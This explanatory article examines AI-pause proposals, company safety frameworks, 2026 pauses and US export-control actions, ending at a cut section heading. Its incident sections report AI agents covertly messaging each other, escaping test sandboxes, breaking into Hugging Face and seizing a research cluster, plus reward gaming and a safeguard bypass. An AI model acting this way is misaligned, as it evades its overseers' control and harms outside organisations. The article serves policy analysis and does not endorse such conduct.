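# Can regulation stop unsafe AI development, and does a pause need a safer alternative first?

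## What is the argument linking regulation, a pause and a safer alternative?

An AI pause is an enforced halt, either temporary or indefinite, to developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated level. People who call for one mostly want to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they fear that a coming generation of models could escape human control or help someone cause a disaster. Many of them think a pause requires binding regulation, backed by law and penalties, rather than promises that companies can withdraw. Some also argue that governments will not enforce a halt until someone shows them a safer alternative, a different way of building or using AI that gives much of the benefit with demonstrably less risk of catastrophe. If they are right, research on safer AI is politically as well as technically useful, because it can reduce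 what a government gives up when it orders developers to stop.

### From a six-month pause to a ban with conditions

The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

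Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the pause would cover only the largest training runs at a very small number of companies. Existing products would stay on the market, and other AI research would continue. The institute also admitted that the governance measures it wanted, including new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power, would take longer than six months.

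No halt followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had thought the request too small. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second and much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, though Chase Hardin's account of the launch for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines it somewhat less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in".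 Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, the institute reported in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and it later counted 134,015 signatures.

The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause. The 2025 statement instead sets conditions for ending it, but doesn't say who would certify a scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or what programme of work would produce either. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the length of the halt depends on how fast safety research moves, which raises the question of a safer alternative. The demand has since reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

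### Where in a model's life a rule can act

A frontier model starts as a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the network on specialised chips and adjusts the weights until it predicts well what comes next, which enables it to imitate human writing. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that both stages can instil goals nobody chose. Pretraining can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developer wanted.

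The company then has a working model that nobody outside has seen. Its staff can test it, write software with it, and use it to design its successor, which is called automated AI research. Release comes last and takes two main forms. The company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

Lawmakers can therefore intervene at four points: the supply of chips and data centres, the training run, internal use, and release. Which of these they regulate matters. Holden Karnofsky's example of "totally mis-aimed regulation" in *We're Not Ready* (2023) was restricting the deployment of large language models but not their training. He pointed out that a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and that people can make a model more dangerous after training with better tools and fine-tuning. (Karnofsky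 disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI and was married to Anthropic's president.) He also worried that if a ban covered only large training runs, chips and methods would keep improving, so lifting the ban could set off faster progress than if there had been no ban.

In a statement to the US Senate, Bengio asked for a rule requiring developers of potentially catastrophic AI to demonstrate safety before full training and again before deployment. Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to see, and it now worries him most. In the conversation with Wiblin, his chief request to the companies was that they not let untrusted systems design the next generation. A law that applies only at release would not cover that practice.

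### The argument in six steps

The claim that safer AI helps to bring about a pause is a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action is supposed to reach its goal. Laid out in order, the steps are these:

1. Some current AI development risks catastrophe.
2. Developers in competition with one another will not stop by themselves.
3. Binding regulation could stop them.
4. Decision-makers will not enforce a halt whose cost looks unlimited.
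5. A credible safer alternative limits that cost.
6. So building the alternative is part of getting the pause.

People can accept the first premise without thinking catastrophe is likely. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers build transformative systems soon on roughly the present path. Misaligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend. Bengio thinks even a 1 percent chance would be too high. Others reject the premise. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

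The second premise rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. Bengio, speaking to Wiblin, applied the term to both companies and countries. *Theory of Change*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists race dynamics among the reasons no pause exists yet. The Future of Life Institute believed in 2023 that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt unable to do so alone. If so, a law would give them a pause that they want but cannot arrange among themselves.

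The "could" in the third premise is much easier to defend as a claim about what a state can do within its borders than as a claim about the world. Frontier training depends on huge data centres and an intricate supply chain. Even the policy writer Anton Leicht, a determined opponent of a pause, accepts in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that a government could shut that chain down, though not without harm. But one government is not enough. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) holds that a stable long-term moratorium must be lasting, global and enforceable, with a clear list of forbidden activities, a way to verify compliance, and a procedure for violations. Leicht replies that a single country outside such a treaty could become the industry's new home.

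The fourth premise is about politicians. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes policymakers who dismantle safety rules because they fear that a rival country will win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and considers it self-defeating. Officials who think this way are unlikely to volunteer for a pause with no visible end. A reader commenting on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* argued that pausing looks bad for politicians, who would anger the technology lobby and need a good reason to give their constituents, so any proposal should include conditions for resuming. This is a plausible guess about how politicians would behave, but one comment is weak evidence for it.

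Suppose that frontier AI would bring benefits worth *B* each year and that the pause lasts *T* years. The pause then loses benefits worth *B* × *T*. An alternative that supplies a share *s* of those benefits reduces the loss to (1 − *s*) × *B* × *T*. For any *s* below one, the total loss is still unlimited if *T* has no upper limit. An alternative therefore reduces the loss in each year of the pause, but only an end date, or a believable route to an end, limits the total.

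The clearest published version of the fifth premise puts a number on each quantity. It is the "most aspirational theory of change" in David Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The theory assumes that scientists come to agree that there is a feasible way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It also assumes that such systems could in time defend humanity against rogue AI, making it safe to release superhuman agents within 15 years, and that they yield more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. On Dalrymple's modelling assumptions, rivals could then reach a new equilibrium in which they all agree to follow the slower path. By the simple sum above, the 5 percent share barely reduces the loss from following that path, and nearly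 all the reduction comes from the 15-year limit. Both numbers matter in Dalrymple's own model, which is a game between rivals.

The sixth step follows in a weak form. If a halt needs a bounded cost, and a safer alternative helps to bound it, then building one helps. The stronger conclusion, that a pause must *wait* for the alternative, also requires that nothing else would persuade governments in time. The six steps don't rule out other things that might persuade them, such as a fixed end date for the pause, a disaster frightening enough that people disregard the cost, or a public that never much wanted superintelligence.

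### What counts as an alternative

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "alternative" to mean four different things. The most literal meaning is a substitute technology, a different kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the push towards AI that acts on its own across almost all tasks creates a need for another approach. They propose Scientist AI, a system built to explain and predict without goals of its own. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI is another example of a substitute technology.

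Other writers mean a condition for ending the pause and a plan for meeting it, which need not involve safer AI. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that a ban cannot last forever, since researchers will find more efficient methods or someone will evade the rules. They would use the decades a ban might provide to raise human intelligence biologically, until researchers are capable enough to get superintelligence right at the first attempt. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Karnofsky's ideal pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI a certain distance with negligible catastrophic risk, and would start again once AI had advanced that far.

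A third group points to AI that already exists. The 2023 letter promised a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it had and adapt to them. Two signatories of the 2025 statement, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry, said that superintelligence is unnecessary for getting the benefits of AI. Harari referred to *building* controllable tools, so this position overlaps with the first. According to *We need positive visions of the future*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, many technically minded people see a pause as "choosing to die slowly", because it would leave them with ageing, institutional decay and the other troubles they hoped superintelligence would cure. Today's chatbots do not solve those problems, so this position fails to persuade some of the people it needs to win over.

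The last kind of alternative is a policy that a government keeps ready for a crisis. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) advise against overregulating now and recommend building the state's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* similarly argues that a framework should exist beforehand, because many people find a global pause unpalatable today but a single breakthrough could bring human-level AI within months. Both proposals are alternatives to pausing now, unlike Scientist AI, which is an alternative to the present kind of AI.

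### Needed for what?

A pause has to be adopted, enforced and maintained, and a safer alternative might be needed for one of these steps but useless for another. Leicht expects that American politicians in an election season would pass a domestic moratorium but put off the treaty that would make it effective, and that computing power, money and talent would then regroup abroad. In that case, the pause would be adopted but not enforced. Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a moratorium based on executive orders would be bad, because enforcement would be spotty and the orders would likely be reversed when the other party next took power.

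An alternative may help at one stage and do harm at another. A promising substitute could win votes for a pause, but permission to keep running some AI leaves the chips and data centres in place. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, another LessWrong essay, makes this its main argument. A state that no longer wanted to follow the treaty could use its authorised machines for forbidden work within days by fine-tuning a model it already has. If the parties had dismantled the chip supply chain, the same state would need years to rebuild it, and the others would have that long to respond without a war. On the third stage, Yudkowsky and Soares support half of the argument. They want the ban now, without a substitute, but agree that it will eventually need a way out.

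Two objections apply to the whole scheme. The first is that no alternative is needed. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* makes this objection, and *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* supports it with historical examples, listing technologies such as nuclear power and geoengineering that existing institutions have held back for long periods. The second objection, made by critics of Scientist AI whom Wiblin cites, is that the alternative would come too late. This objection became stronger in May 2026, when Nora Ammann wrote in the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis that frontier AI had moved faster than the programme expected and that timely international consensus on its approach had become less likely.

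## Would AI developers stop without a law?

The argument's second premise, that competing developers will not stop by themselves, had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Each voluntarily halted part of its training, although neither had a safer kind of AI to turn to. Both resumed most of the work within weeks.

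### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test how well their models can hack, so that they know what safeguards the models need before release. In these tests, the models run as agents, which means they take actions on a computer, such as running code, and can work for a long time without human direction. Developers confine them to sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the outside world.

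OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traced the failure of its sandboxes to May. Agents meant to work separately began leaving one another messages in a shared internal software store, and they found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know that agents were using it to exchange messages. Their staff rebuilt the store, unintentionally wiping the messages, and testing resumed.

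By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Within days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. Staff connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

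Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched them on for these tests. It later concluded that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

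### What each company paused

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the break-in and the possibility that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

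OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, less than six weeks after staff linked the break-in to the company's own agents.

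By then OpenAI had isolated its sandboxes more strongly and restricted their internet access. It had also extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must now stop the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

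OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one kind of misbehaviour, but OpenAI cautioned in a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

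Outsiders examined the incident more closely than the restart. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account of events, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. But OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided for itself that it had met them. When it announced the restart, it named no outside body that had approved it.

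After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

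The pause that followed was narrower than the news coverage suggested. In Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), limits the pause to "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The company had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests.

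Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by the time it published the post on 31 August. The reopened high-risk environments had a new classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. Other environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or install a better version of the classifier. Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the three incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. As at OpenAI, the outside investigation dealt with what had gone wrong, and the company decided when to resume.

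### What the pauses show about competition

OpenAI held back its largest training run while competitors kept going, so the claim that no developer will stop unless its competitors do is now false in its simplest form. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said this contrast might put the two companies on different release schedules. OpenAI said new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

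But the delay was short, and OpenAI kept its place among the leaders. It published Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch, six days after restarting the large run. Engineers could also meet the company's conditions for resuming, such as better sandboxes and wider monitoring, in weeks. People who want a pause on superintelligence would require a scientific consensus that the work is safe, which is a harder condition, and nobody knows how long it would take to meet.

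The companies also had ordinary business reasons to fix these problems. Agents that break out of a sandbox can damage their own developer, as OpenAI's did, and a model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product. This may explain why Anthropic had slowed down earlier in the year, before any of the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing most new features.

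All of this is evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks when it can see the danger and knows what to fix. No company has yet stopped for months while its rivals continued, or stopped over a danger it did not know how to fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

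### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies once planned for longer stops. From 2023 they published voluntary safety frameworks, in which a developer names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In older versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

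Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now keeps one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

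Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. It wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The clearest case was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. By the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

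In the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep to the stricter list when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is sensible for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but it means someone else has to assure Anthropic that the others are complying. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

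OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has an escape clause. The April 2025 edition allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are real constraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework again.

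Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since OpenAI's framework did slow Astra six months later. But Anthropic's revision of its policy is the best evidence that developers would not hold to a long pause without a law. Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions, and it withdrew the promise before those conditions were met, partly because it expected its rivals not to stop.

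### Employees ask for the means to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, Pacing the Frontier. Their only request is that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research at the frontier. They explain that companies and countries are all under pressure not to slow down alone.

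On the first day, 28 July 2026, the list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. A copy made by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signatures from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

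The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also disagreed about what they were asking for, in comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in.

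The statement is credible evidence of competitive pressure because the people who made it experience that pressure. It also suits their employers, who can keep building at full speed while they wait for governments to act.

Anthropic had made a bolder request on 4 June, before the break-in. It became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its successors without meaningful human oversight. In June its condition for a pause was global coordination. Its August post was more specific, asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

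Pachocki was willing to slow down before the industry had shared safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed.

### A limit on how well models predict text

In November Pachocki suggested how to measure such a standard. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability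 would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned the idea into a public proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would move over time, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The proposal resembles Karnofsky's ideal pause, which would also end and begin again in stages, and it includes a condition for raising each limit.

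Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Developers could game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

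In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how fast models improve when perplexity is held fixed. Among models with downloadable weights, scores on a combined capability index rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, two years under a perplexity limit would produce about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and there is reason to expect faster progress, because companies under a limit would put their effort into whatever methods it still allowed.

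A perplexity limit would therefore slow development without halting it, and it would be voluntary. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each laboratory could adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer that fell behind by keeping such a promise would have the same reason to revise it that Anthropic gave in February. By early December the exchange had produced two sets of figures and an offer to collaborate, but no agreed limit.

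### The antitrust problem

Companies that try to agree on a limit run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Anthropic wrote in August that pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry, and it asked for a lawful and effective mechanism.

Speaking in favour of a slowdown is very different from making a secret deal. Negotiating the details of a shared limit would be legally riskier, because the companies would be agreeing among themselves how fast each may develop its products.

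A company can still pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer. The legal risk applies to a coordinated pause, which is the kind both companies say they need. A limit set by law would avoid most of that risk, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

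## Can a national government stop unsafe AI development by law?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release and without passing a new law. A national government can therefore take a frontier model off the market within hours. It would have much more trouble stopping a training run, or a company's private use of a model it has trained. No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before doing either, and regulators learn about both mostly from the developers.

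### Six legal instruments

Lawmakers have six main ways to restrain an AI developer. The six differ in which stage of development they can stop, what triggers them, and how authorities would learn of a violation.

| Instrument | Stage it can stop | What triggers it | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Any stage the text names, including training | Starting the forbidden activity | Inspections, data-centre records, whistleblowers |
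| Licence | Training or internal use, before it begins | Plans that cross a threshold, such as an amount of compute | The same, plus audits of licence holders |
| Approval before release | Release only | A developer's plan to sell or publish a model | Easily, because a release is public |
| Mandatory safety plan with penalties | None directly | The size of the developer or the model | The developer's own reports, whistleblowers, regulators' questions |
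| Liability | None in advance | Harm, and someone willing to sue | Lawsuits and the documents they force into the open |
| Export controls | Transfers of chips, weights and perhaps access to foreigners | A listing, or a letter to one company | Customs checks and company records |

A ban covers only the stages written into it, such as building, selling or using a system. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, bans companies only from marketing, putting into service or using AI systems for practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. Companies can still build such systems, as a lawyer points out in the LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*.

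Requiring a licence to train would stop a developer before the dangerous model exists. Approval before release may come too late, because thieves could already have stolen the finished model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that staff could accidentally leak it, and that a capable enough model might recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. But a training licence is harder to police than approval before release. Large training runs need a great many chips, so inspectors could look for them in data-centre records. Internal use of a model runs on the same machines as a company's ordinary work, and inspectors would need the company's logs to tell them apart.

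Under a law requiring safety plans, the developer writes its own rules and the state punishes it for hiding or breaking them. Such a law would stop a training run only if the plan required it, and the developer can usually change the plan. Liability for damages makes companies more careful, but a catastrophe would cause more harm than a company could pay for with everything it owns.

In the United States, a president cannot create most of these measures alone. An analysis in Just Security concluded that the administration could not lawfully require licenses for AI models without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A statute already authorizes export controls, which is probably why officials turned to them in June.

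### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

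Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

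The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to another article in Just Security. It does not have to consult the public first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

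The legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a "deemed export", which requires a release of technology to a foreign person. But Fable's users never see its weights or source code when they type a question, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

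Commerce could respond that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of Fable's replies, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill in January extending export law to remote access. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

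The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's method had found some software flaws and produced code to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. Its test results support the complaint that the order had no clear threshold, although they come from the company the order restrained.

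Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June Commerce removed the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. The condition for lifting the controls was thus a repair that engineers could finish in two weeks, and officials worked it out with Anthropic after imposing the controls.

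The order did not restrict training, and it restricted internal use only in part. Anthropic employees who were Americans or permanent residents could keep working with both models, while their foreign colleagues lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order itself did not forbid American customers to use the models, so a company that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving them.

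It also worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are public, export controls have to act at some other point in the supply chain.

### Permission without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing,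 and it sets no penalty for developers who decline to take part.

OpenAI was the next company to release a frontier model. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change of plan "bad news". OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a public release, and the model became public the next day.

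The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but OpenAI's behaviour fits the think tank's account. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secret rules are hard to challenge, and the think tank worries that a president could use them to favour friendly companies. They are also a poor basis for a long pause, since the next president could drop them without asking Congress.

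The GPT-5.6 review had a more basic limit, which is that it concerned who could have the model after release, while the trouble occurred in OpenAI's own tests. When the administration cleared the model on 8 July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped their sandboxes and were days from breaking into Hugging Face. Some of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the series that officials had just approved.

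### The EU, California and New York

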